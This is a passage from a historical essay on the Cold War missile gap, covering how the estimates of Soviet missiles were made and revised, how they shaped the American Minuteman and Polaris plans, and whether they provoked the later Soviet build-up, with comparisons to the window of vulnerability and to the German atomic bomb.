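Three new pieces of intelligence settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which had more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. That summer, better satellite pictures showed that suspected launch sites were either something else or barely begun. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done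 much to promote the missile gap, published the gist of the secret estimate in the Washington Post.

### Why the missile estimates were so high

Analysts could follow test flights by radar, but they could not see inside missile factories, and the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960 was on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, including one at Plesetsk that was in fact an ICBM site. Because coverage was so incomplete, failing to find missiles was weak evidence that there were none. An April 1960 review of about 95 suspected sites confirmed only one, the test range itself, and listed four more as possible.

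Analysts therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. The CIA, Army and Navy took the pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958 and 1959 as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought it meant that the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. Some intelligence officers at SAC told visitors that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

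Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, made a better argument from the lack of evidence. He used what contractors had told the agency about American missile bases to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of workers, perhaps half a million, and many factories. An effort that large should have left traces, and nobody had found any.

All the agencies missed a decision in Moscow. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and used a fuel that crews could not leave in it for long. American analysts later concluded that some time in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful and wait for a better missile. But the Soviets kept testing the missile in 1959, and analysts reasonably took this, the strongest evidence they had, to mean that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

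Some of the analysts would have preferred to give no figures. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the NIEs, wrote in a briefing note that the evidence on deployment was fragmentary and that he would have waited if the weapon had been less important. But the ICBM was too dangerous to wait, and military planners needed a number. The note survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file built around a secret paper that the analyst Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968.

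Where estimators lacked evidence, they assumed the worst. Garthoff's account of why they thought this prudent applies especially strongly here, because they were considering a surprise attack that might destroy the American bombers on the ground.

The wording of the estimates also misled people. Until 1960 the published and leaked figures mostly described what the Soviets could build if they tried, while the American figures beside them were actual production plans. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, calls this a comparison of apples and oranges. In 1959 the Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets "could" soon have three missiles for every American one, and many people took this as a prediction.

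In January 1960 the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones described what the Soviets would probably do. Critics suspected a trick, and at a Senate hearing on 29 January Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed the basis of its estimates. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, replied that this change only partly explained the new figures, because his analysts also had more evidence about Soviet tests.

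Asking analysts for the probable number of Soviet missiles instead of the possible number corrected only part of the error. The 1957 forecast for mid-1961 had been up to 500. The new "probable" range was 140 to 200, and even the bottom of that range was 35 times the true number. The change could not help much while nobody in Washington knew what Soviet leaders had decided.

Several agencies and contractors gained from high estimates. A high estimate of Soviet missiles justified building more American missiles and bombers, which gave the Air Force a bigger share of the defence budget. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Symington that the Soviets had carried out far more than the six ICBM tests the CIA had counted. A committee led by an Air Force colonel investigated and found no support for this. Lanphier's sources may have counted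 tests of shorter-range missiles. He also argued that the CIA must have miscounted, because six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles. The test count was indeed inconsistent with the forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the forecast was wrong.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the overestimates, since the CIA had no missiles to sell and still overestimated badly. Low estimates also served the interests of the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. This was one reason few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took those estimates seriously. Officials could use an agency's interests to judge how far to trust it, but not to determine which agency was right.

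The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately helped inflate the American estimates. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. Penkovsky also told his handlers that Khrushchev was exaggerating.

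### The same evidence in London

British intelligence had much the same raw data, including tracking of Soviet missile tests by the American radar in Turkey, but was generally less alarmed about ICBMs. *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a doctoral thesis based on British government files, finds no British equivalent of the missile gap. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produced the government's agreed assessments, expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it. It also had information that the Soviet Union was slowing its ICBM programme to give priority to spacecraft.

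The JIC treated Soviet boasts with more suspicion. When the Soviet press reported in 1958 that the country was already producing missiles with a range of 8,000 nautical miles, the committee said its own evidence did not confirm this. In January 1960 it noted that Khrushchev frequently exaggerated Soviet progress to intimidate the West. O'Daly adds that military and industrial interests seem to have had little influence on British estimates.

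British analysts were sometimes wrong about ICBMs. In May 1959 the JIC thought the Soviets might have the missile in service by 1961 and "even hundreds" by 1962, but the true figure for mid-1962 was 38. Britain's ICBM estimates were more accurate overall, but its estimates of the shorter-range missiles that could reach London were worse. In 1959 its analysts thought the Soviets might have 700 to 800 of one type.

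Britain was developing its own missile, Blue Streak, for underground silos in southern England. The government cancelled it in 1960, partly from fear that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy the missiles in the ground. O'Daly concludes that the intelligence behind this decision later proved inaccurate. Cost mattered too, and other accounts treat it as the main reason. Still, a high estimate of Soviet missiles helped to end a missile programme in Britain, while in the United States high estimates served as an argument for building more. Whether a government responds by building or cancelling weapons depends on which weapons it already has and what it fears will happen to them.

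### Secret numbers in a public campaign

The first document to alarm the American public was a secret report by a panel of outside experts, not an intelligence estimate. In 1957 President Eisenhower had asked the panel how to improve warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians. The Gaither report, named after the panel's chairman, Rowan Gaither, is dated 7 November 1957, a month after Sputnik. It warned that SAC's bombers were vulnerable on their bases. Details soon reached the press, and one newspaper ran the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

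The Gaither panel had already finished its work when the first estimate of 500 missiles was made. Kaplan dates that estimate to 12 November, and CIA historians date it to December. In the 1968 paper that the CIA kept, Stoertz wrote that the NIEs "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it", and he attributed the crisis to the Soviet tests and satellites and to public comparisons of Soviet forecasts with American plans. He had helped to produce the estimates, so he was not a neutral judge, but the order of events supports him on the origin of the alarm. By Bird and Bird's account, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Anyone with a radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit, and it would have frightened Americans whatever their analysts had written.

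The estimates had more influence on how long the alarm lasted and what form it took. Some of the country's most influential defence thinkers worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that depended on the Air Force. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, so RAND saw mainly Air Force figures and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. Its strategists tested their conclusions by supposing that the Soviets had only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this left a generous margin for error, but Army and Navy analysts were by then forecasting about 50. In January 1959 RAND's Albert Wohlstetter took the argument that a surprise attack could easily destroy SAC to a wider audience in his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He insisted that comparing numbers of missiles missed the point, but his case still relied on the high estimates.

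Democrats in Congress were in a similar position. Symington and his colleagues heard mostly Air Force figures and knew nothing of the U-2. When Symington told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the CIA was misleading him, the president answered that the senator's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, but he could not explain further. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, had looked into the bomber gap after it vanished and reported on the false assumptions about Soviet production. The report made Eisenhower confident that the missile gap would vanish too, but he could not explain why to voters because the evidence was secret.

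John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. That October he told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead "in those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s. Thielmann writes that Kennedy had heard lower figures from administration officials but preferred those of the Air Force. Even the lower figures were far too high. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, and the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during the supposed gap.

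### Minuteman and Polaris

After Kennedy won the election, his administration had to decide how many missiles to buy. The two main types were Minuteman, a small ICBM that could wait for years in an underground silo, and Polaris, which submarines could launch underwater. In late September 1961, days after the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs to between 10 and 25, the White House received a draft of McNamara's proposals for the next six years.

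McNamara wanted 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967 and 1,000 a year later, along with 656 Polaris missiles. By his own figures, the United States had 122 long-range missiles in mid-1961: 36 Atlas, six Titan and 80 Polaris. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs, although McNamara put the number at 25 to 50. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The missile gap still had a bearing on the force planned after the gap had disappeared. The new intelligence had corrected the count of current Soviet missiles, but McNamara was planning for the future. He expected 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964 and gave about 850 as the Air Force's pessimistic figure. Both match the estimate of June 1961, made before the September correction. The lower end of his range was not far off, since the Soviet force levelled off for a time in the mid-1960s at 209.

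The Air Force's worst-case estimate of Soviet missiles may have mattered more than McNamara's own forecast. He reassured Kennedy that, even if the Air Force was right, the two countries would be level in mid-1964 with about 850 ICBMs each. His tables for that date list 135 Atlas, 114 Titan and 600 Minuteman missiles, a total of 849. He doesn't say he chose the American number to match the highest Soviet estimate, but he wrote that the United States had "no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered".

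McNamara also gave reasons that depended less on estimates of Soviet missiles. His staff had listed between 1,350 and 2,200 targets in the Soviet Union for 1967, including 200 in cities and industrial areas and 150 bomber bases. They calculated how much each force could destroy after a surprise Soviet attack. In the middle case, McNamara's force and the larger one that the Air Force and Navy wanted would each destroy 79 percent of urban industrial floor space. The larger force would destroy 25 percent of Soviet missiles in hardened silos instead of 7 percent, but McNamara didn't think this was worth another $10 billion over five years.

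The hardened silos, which made up between 400 and 1,100 of the 1967 targets, were a forecast. McNamara acknowledged that there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening their missiles, but he included the silos because hardening would be a logical step for the Soviets to take. If he had been trying to destroy all the silos, this forecast would have driven the size of the American force. But the planned force would have destroyed 7 percent of them, so it was evidently sized for something else.

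Pressure from the Air Force is a rival explanation for the size of the missile force. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967, and 300 more on mobile launchers. It asked for money for 600 of the silo missiles in a single year, when McNamara proposed 100. He may have regarded 1,000 as the lowest figure that the generals would accept, though the memorandum doesn't prove it. A footnote shows that service pressure could change his numbers. On 11 September 1961 the military chiefs complained that retiring the old B-47 bombers would leave a temporary shortage of nuclear firepower. McNamara then added five wings of B-47s to his plan, although nobody had revised an estimate of Soviet strength in the meantime.

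The influence of Congress is harder to judge. Congress had forced money for bombers on Eisenhower in 1956, and several senators who had led the attack over missiles were now powerful supporters of Kennedy. He had also campaigned on the missile gap and would have found it awkward to ask for a small missile force a year later. McNamara's memorandum doesn't discuss congressional opinion, but it is a military argument addressed to the president, so it might omit political reasons even if they were decisive.

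Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, asked at the time whether the planned missile numbers rested on an exaggerated National Intelligence Estimate, and whether such a large American force might encourage a Soviet build-up, according to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare. He argued for fewer missiles, with little success. A meeting in November 1961 settled on 1,200 ICBMs, close to the 1,231 Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles that McNamara had proposed for 1967. If the account is right, officials considered the effect of the discredited estimate and left the number more or less unchanged.

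The estimates probably affected where the missiles went more than how many there were. The fear behind the missile gap was that a Soviet first strike would destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. In the late 1950s the Air Force responded by spreading its bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air. Kaplan argues that it accepted these measures readily because they justified more aircraft. It resisted underground bomber shelters, which would have made the other measures less necessary. McNamara's increases went entirely into silos, submarines and mobile launchers that could survive an attack. Even the low Army and Navy estimates would have supported some of this, though less urgently, since Soviet missiles were certainly coming.

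In the same memorandum McNamara rejected building enough missiles to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it risked "the provocation of an arms race". He also told Kennedy that nobody could know how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in the mid-1960s, because Soviet leaders might not yet have decided, and their decisions "will be influenced by our own decisions". Garthoff found that estimators almost always overlooked this influence. After four years of overestimating the Soviet force, American analysts tended to underestimate its growth for the rest of the decade, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

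## Whether the Soviet Union built in response

The missile gap was self-fulfilling only if the Soviet Union built missiles because of how the United States reacted to it. American records show in detail how Washington reacted to its own estimates, but Moscow's reaction is much harder to establish. Most people who have argued about it were Americans with a stake in the answer.

### From 209 launchers to 1,450

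By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union had 209 operational ICBM launchers from 1963 to 1965, then began to deploy a third generation of missiles. Wohlstetter, in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), cites official American counts of 340 launchers in October 1966 and 720 a year later. In 1971 the force reached 1,450, the number Air Force intelligence had forecast for 1966.

These figures fit two explanations. One is that American alarm led the United States to build its missile force, which frightened the Soviet Union into building the force that the Air Force had feared. The other is that the Soviet Union always meant to have a large missile force, and the Air Force was wrong only about the date, by five years.

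Most of the first 209 Soviet launchers cannot have been a reply to the Minuteman decision. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate from October of that year, reported 18 Soviet ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers, including unfinished ones. The Soviets had begun work on all 18 before December 1961, so they must have planned them before or around the time the White House settled the size of the Minuteman force in November 1961. If the Soviets did respond, they did so with the later build-up.

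According to the same estimate, Soviet crews stopped deploying ICBMs in the summer and autumn of 1962, apparently for technical reasons. The analysts called 1962 "a year of reappraisal" and thought that Soviet planners had made important new decisions about the programme. Records of those decisions would be especially useful to a historian of the missile gap, because they would show whether the planners discussed American missiles.

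### What Moscow heard in October 1961

Soviet leaders knew that the United States was building up. According to Weapons and Warfare, Kennedy listed his increases at a press conference on 11 October 1961, including 14 percent more for defence. A week later Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that Western aggressiveness had forced the socialist countries to step up their own military efforts. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly described American strength as 600 strategic bombers, six Polaris submarines and dozens of ICBMs. He said the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. American officials also briefed their NATO allies, with pictures, expecting Soviet spies to pass the message on. On 23 October the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, repeated Kennedy's list to the congress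 and dismissed Gilpatric's speech as a threat that did not frighten anyone.

This is good evidence that Soviet leaders knew, but weaker evidence that they responded by building missiles. At the congress, Khrushchev announced the test of a 50-megaton bomb, which one of the scientists involved later described as more about intimidation than military need. A leader who wants to spend more on weapons also has good reason to blame the enemy.

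Gilpatric was publicising the corrected estimate, which showed the United States far ahead. Before he spoke, American officials had worried that the news might lead the Soviets to rush to catch up. For four years Khrushchev had enjoyed some of the benefits of a large missile force without building one, because many Americans believed that he had it or soon would. Once they stopped believing it, he needed real missiles. If that is why he built them, the Soviet Union was reacting to the end of American belief in a missile gap. The two-country model allows for this with its term for a direct reaction to the estimate, which here would be negative, since a lower American estimate would have led to more Soviet missiles. The dates are consistent with this conjecture, but also with several others.

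### Warnings in Washington

Weapons and Warfare's unsigned history reports Kaysen's 1961 warning that the planned force might encourage a Soviet build-up. A better source, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, shows that the White House discussed the idea. Taylor summarised the doubts of the officials who had reviewed McNamara's budget, including whether the proposed forces would lead the Soviet Union to step up its plans. The memorandum suggested that if the United States built more than it needed to retaliate against cities, the Soviets might make a major increase "which they otherwise might not do".

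That is effectively the no-publication baseline. The reviewers admitted that the question was difficult to analyse with confidence. They suggested that, if it seemed significant, the administration could present the January budget to stress that the American build-up was slowing. Most of them already thought the planned force was larger than military needs justified, especially given the latest intelligence.

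In an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen later said he had thought the numbers at least twice too high. His reasons were that a smaller force would be enough to deter an attack and that lower estimates of Soviet forces meant there was less to shoot at. Neither reason concerned provocation. He did raise provocation in October 1963, in comments published by the State Department, but he was discussing an enormous programme of 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion of defences, which he expected to provoke a significant Soviet response. The warnings show that informed people thought a reaction likely, but those people had no more access to Soviet decisions than anybody else in Washington.

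McNamara made the best-known statement of the case on 18 September 1967, when he told a meeting of news editors and publishers that actions by either side, "or even realistically potential actions", necessarily trigger reactions by the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race. If potential actions are enough, a forecast could set off the process. McNamara had not always thought this way. In December 1962 he privately advised Kennedy to take any reasonable requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", according to *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) by Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center. Krepon calls the 1967 speech "deeply conflicted", because McNamara also used it to endorse a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China.

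McNamara knew the American side firsthand, but he had failed to foresee the Soviet build-up he was explaining. In April 1965 he had told *U.S. News and World Report* that there was no sign of the Soviets seeking a nuclear force as large as the American one. When he gave the 1967 speech, their ICBM force was partway through a year in which it doubled. An action-reaction theory explained the surprise, but he could have sincerely believed it and still been wrong about why the Soviets were building.

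### Fifty-one forecasts

McNamara's critics disputed the first step in his argument, the claim that Americans habitually overestimate the Soviet threat and then overreact. In 1974 Wohlstetter, whose 1959 article on surprise attack had relied on the high missile estimates, tested that claim against newly declassified figures. He collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972 from the Defense Secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He left out short-term forecasts, which mostly predicted that the Soviets would finish launchers they had already started.

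This gave him 51 forecasts, each with a low and a high figure. The Soviet force ended up larger than the middle of the range in 49 cases and larger than the high figure in 42. It was never smaller than the low figure. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged two-thirds of the number the Soviets eventually had. The error is bigger if we count only the ICBMs added after each forecast, because the Soviets added about three times as many as the Secretary had expected.

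Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters to the opposite extreme. They had also assumed that Soviet leaders shared an American theory of the time that about 200 missiles were enough to destroy the other side's cities and deter it. The October 1963 estimate, for example, forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969 and reported no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers.

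The count refutes the claim that Americans always overestimated. It also rules out one version of the self-fulfilling story, in which repeated inflated forecasts sustained the Soviet build-up through the 1960s, because the forecasts of those years were too low. However, the 51 cases are not fully independent. Many cover the same weapons in overlapping years, so a single failure to foresee the build-up that began in 1966 would produce many misses.

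The count also doesn't settle what effect the missile gap had. It begins in 1962, after the inflated estimates had already affected American plans. If the Soviet Union was reacting late to American missiles, forecasters who ignored the reaction would have predicted too few Soviet missiles, as Wohlstetter found they did. The underestimates could therefore have occurred whether or not the Soviet Union built in response.

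Wohlstetter also argued that expecting a build-up need not lead to one. He ridiculed a 1958 study by the National Planning Association, which had imagined the Soviets needing 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then building half a million to destroy those. The half million would have cost more than the American national product, and any government would have stopped long before. He gave real cases in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. McNamara decided against a large missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it with more missiles. In the early 1950s, by contrast, advisers underestimated hydrogen bombs and long-range rockets, which helped to justify vast spending on bomber defences that might have looked futile under a correct forecast.

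Britain's cancellation of Blue Streak also supports Wohlstetter's point that no fixed rule determines how a government responds. He added that if "reaction" includes doing nothing or spending less, the action-reaction thesis is true by definition and explains nothing. In the missile gap, however, the American government did respond by building, and the open question is what Moscow did next.

### Whether American restraint made any difference

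American missile numbers stopped growing just as Soviet numbers began to rise rapidly. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles by 1968 and kept those numbers through 1972, though it replaced older missiles with better ones, according to a planning document held by the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told a House committee in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build," and that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint.

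People who reject the action-reaction thesis often cite Brown's remark, and it does count against a simple version of the thesis, in which each side adjusts its spending to the other's from year to year. The remark is weaker evidence against the thesis if the Soviets were trying to catch up, because a country that is far behind and wants equality will keep building even when its opponent stops. But by 1971 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, and it went on adding warheads, which a wish for equal numbers of missiles doesn't explain.

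The fullest modern attack on the thesis is *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, by Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021). They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, with money from the Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations. Their openly political purpose was to answer critics of the current programme to replace American nuclear weapons. They accepted that the two countries influenced each other, but found no empirical evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They also interviewed former officials, who called the thesis "deeply flawed" and "foolish".

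Their question differs from the one at issue here. Building might speed up a rival even if restraint doesn't slow it, and their history starts in the late 1960s, after any effect of the missile gap had already occurred. The interviews are mainly evidence of what American officials believed. According to a statement from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), opponents of missile defence had promised that American inaction would end further Soviet ICBM deployments. In one sense it did, because the number of launchers hardly changed after 1971. But from 1974 the Soviets fitted their missiles with several warheads each, which the 1972 arms treaty had not restricted.

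Trachtenberg and colleagues quote two more telling studies. John Hines and two colleagues carried out the first for the Pentagon in 1995, using interviews with former Soviet officials and officers. They concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the growth in numbers came mainly from a huge defence industry's need for steady production. This supports the view that the Soviet Union would have built a large force anyway, though the United States may have influenced the kind of weapons it built. The study covers 1965 to 1985, so it starts after the reappraisal of 1962.

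The other is a secret Pentagon history of the arms competition from 1945 to 1972 by Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger commissioned it in 1974 because, according to William Burr's commentary in Wampler (2009), he thought ignorance of the recent past was handicapping the debate on nuclear policy. The historians finished it in March 1981, at more than a thousand pages. They asked whether each side was imitating the other, defending itself or acting on its own initiative. They concluded that neither country had developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, and that the record showed "complex patterns of mutual influence".

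Trachtenberg and colleagues cite this against the action-reaction thesis, but in the same passage May and his colleagues equally reject any theory of "inexorable Soviet designs". Their wording also leaves open a delayed reaction, which is the kind the missile gap would have caused. May and his colleagues had exceptional access to American files, but for the Soviet side they had to rely partly on what American intelligence believed, so their history is not fully independent of the estimates on this question.

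### Other reasons to build

By 1963 the Soviet Union had shown that it would build hundreds of missiles when it had a design that worked. The October 1963 estimate counted about 675 launch positions for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe. American analysts admitted they did not understand why Moscow wanted so many. Wohlstetter points out that American forecasts for these missiles had been far too low, and that by 1963 this error roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs. Nobody has suggested that the Soviets built them because of a forecast. This supports a high baseline for what the Soviets would have built anyway. The first Soviet ICBM was too clumsy to deploy widely and the next ones had defects, so the big ICBM force may have had to wait for a better missile.

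The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended with the Soviet Union withdrawing its missiles from the island while the United States held a large lead in long-range weapons. A government that has just backed down has a strong motive to catch up, especially when its rival's lead is large. Two years later Khrushchev lost power, and his successors had their own priorities. The defence industry that Hines and his colleagues described was another possible cause of the buildup.

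These causes overlap in time, and several depend on each other. The American lead in 1962 came partly from the missile gap and partly from decisions Eisenhower had made before it, so even a Soviet document that read "we must match the Americans" would not show how much the estimates mattered. A historian would still have to know how large the American force would have been without the estimates.

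Kaysen remembered McNamara asking for 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 submarines with 16 missiles each. He thought 500 or 600 Minuteman and between half and two-thirds of the submarines would have been enough, a difference of about 600 to 800 missiles. If the inflated estimates caused all of that difference, and the Soviets matched each extra missile with an ICBM, the estimates would explain roughly half to two-thirds of the 1,241 launchers that the Soviet Union added by 1971. Both assumptions are generous, because Kaysen also blamed campaign promises and Air Force pressure, and there is no evidence that the Soviets matched missiles one for one. Even on these assumptions, about a third or more of the build-up would have had other causes.

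### The window of vulnerability

Twenty years after the missile gap, the United States went through a similar alarm, and this time Soviet records on the weapons themselves are available. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares the American estimates with these records, which come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

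In the 1970s the Soviet Union replaced many of its ICBMs with ones that carried four to ten warheads and could aim each at a different target. In 1976 a panel known as Team B reviewed the American intelligence on Soviet forces and took a much darker view than the CIA. Its report influenced later National Intelligence Estimates, which described the Soviet Union as aiming to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. By the late 1970s American strategists were warning of a "window of vulnerability" in the 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos before the United States could deploy new missiles.

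The danger depended mostly on accuracy, because a warhead has to land close to a hardened silo to destroy it. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads fall. American analysts also had to estimate how much blast pressure Soviet silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi), because that decided how many missiles would survive an American reply.

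| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first missiles with several warheads | 400–470 metres | 650–700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Strength of silos | 5,000 psi, and up to 25,000 | 1,500 psi at most |
| ICBM warheads in 1988 | about 10,000 | about 6,500 |

The last figure comes from multiplying out Podvig's table of deployed missiles. The CIA and other agencies had misjudged the missiles' accuracy even before Team B, whose influence moved the estimate from 470 to 400 metres. The greater exaggeration came after 1977, when the Soviets tested improved versions of their missiles and American analysts mistook them for a new generation they had expected to see in the 1980s.

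The estimates helped lead to the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible. It then recommended putting the MX into existing Minuteman silos, whose supposed vulnerability had been the argument for a new missile.

The Soviet Union hardly responded to the American build-up in its ICBM warhead numbers during the 1980s. In a fierce internal debate of the late 1960s and early 1970s, known in Moscow as the "small civil war", Soviet planners had decided to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. Podvig's table gives about 6,450 for 1985 and 6,500 for 1988, both within the planned range. This is the clearest evidence in the record for the view that the rival follows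 its own plan.

American forces did influence what kind of missiles the Soviets chose. The "small civil war" was about whether to keep a force in weak silos, which would be useful only if it fired first, or to build one that could survive an attack and retaliate. The planners chose missiles with multiple warheads in stronger silos, and later missiles on trucks and trains. Planning to survive an attack means considering the attacker's weapons. So the American missile force, which the missile gap had helped to justify, may have contributed to the Soviet weapons that caused the next alarm. Podvig doesn't make this argument, and stresses instead that Soviet leaders picked three different missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on converting silos.

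Part of the forecast came true, but late. In 1983 the Soviet Union decided to develop two missiles with an accuracy of about 220 metres, and it deployed them in 1988. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the ability to destroy Minuteman silos that American intelligence had described a decade earlier. The American build-up was under way by 1983, so the timing is consistent with a self-fulfilling forecast. But Podvig doesn't link the decision to the American missiles. In the late 1970s, when American alarm was at its height, the Soviets had also developed a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate, and they didn't deploy it.

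## Research programmes started by reports of a rival's research

American satellites could photograph a missile silo, but no photograph shows how far a laboratory has got with an idea. Governments assessing a rival's research have to rely more on rumour, announcements by the rival's scientists, and advice from their own scientists, who often need money for their own projects.

### The German atomic bomb

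The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. On 2 August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay on the bomb and the missile gap, quotes the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who explains that German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and that Szilárd and the other émigrés saw no reason why Germany should lose its lead.

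The programme later known as the Manhattan Project received substantial funding only after Roosevelt approved it on 9 October 1941, so the letter alone was probably not enough. At its peak, the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP.

The scientists gave their warning in private, so Germany's leaders could not react to it. Those leaders turned down a crash programme in June 1942 because Albert Speer, who ran arms production, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's principal scientist, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In the two-country model, k was large and m was zero, because the American effort had no influence on Germany's decision.

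Germany's surrender on 7 May 1945 removed the original reason for the bomb. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd asking President Truman to decide himself whether to use it, and to do so only if Japan had refused to surrender. They reminded him that its purpose had been defence against the Nazis. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The programme had continued after the German threat ended because the United States had another enemy and, by then, a working weapon.

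The essay estimates that the scientists' campaign may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. It also speculates that international control would have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. Both suggestions assume that the United States would not have made such an effort in peacetime and that no other country would have built the bomb first. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, however, judges that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb given what they knew in 1942.

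The essay also describes a similar Soviet mistake. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it did. The announcement did not reassure Soviet leaders, who believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

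### Telepathy on the Nautilus

In the winter of 1959–60, two French magazines reported that the Americans had successfully tested telepathy aboard the nuclear submarine Nautilus. In Kuchinov's account, a Duke University student called "Smith" tried to transmit mental images to the vessel on sixteen successive days in the summer of 1958. Ebon (1986), in *Psychic Studies*, writes that Gerald Messadie, author of the *Science et Vie* version, claimed a 70 percent success rate but later admitted to Ebon that he had fallen for a hoax. "Parapsychology in Russia", an article in the newsletter of Duke's parapsychology laboratory, the *Parapsychology Bulletin*, reported that nobody there could find any confirmation of the experiment. Authorities in Washington denied any knowledge of it.

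Ebon writes that Soviet parapsychologists seized on the story as proof of what the Americans were doing. The Bulletin confirms that the report prompted a Moscow popular science magazine to publish an article in December 1960 about telepathy research at Leningrad State University. The university had opened a laboratory for the subject that year under the physiologist Leonid Vasiliev.

Vasiliev was interested in telepathy before the French story appeared, and had run experiments on it in the early 1930s. He also had an ideological argument for the work, which was that a physical explanation of telepathy would take away one of religion's mysteries. Khrushchev's government was more tolerant of such research than Stalin's had been. The hoax probably helped Vasiliev's group win attention, but the laboratory might well have opened without it.

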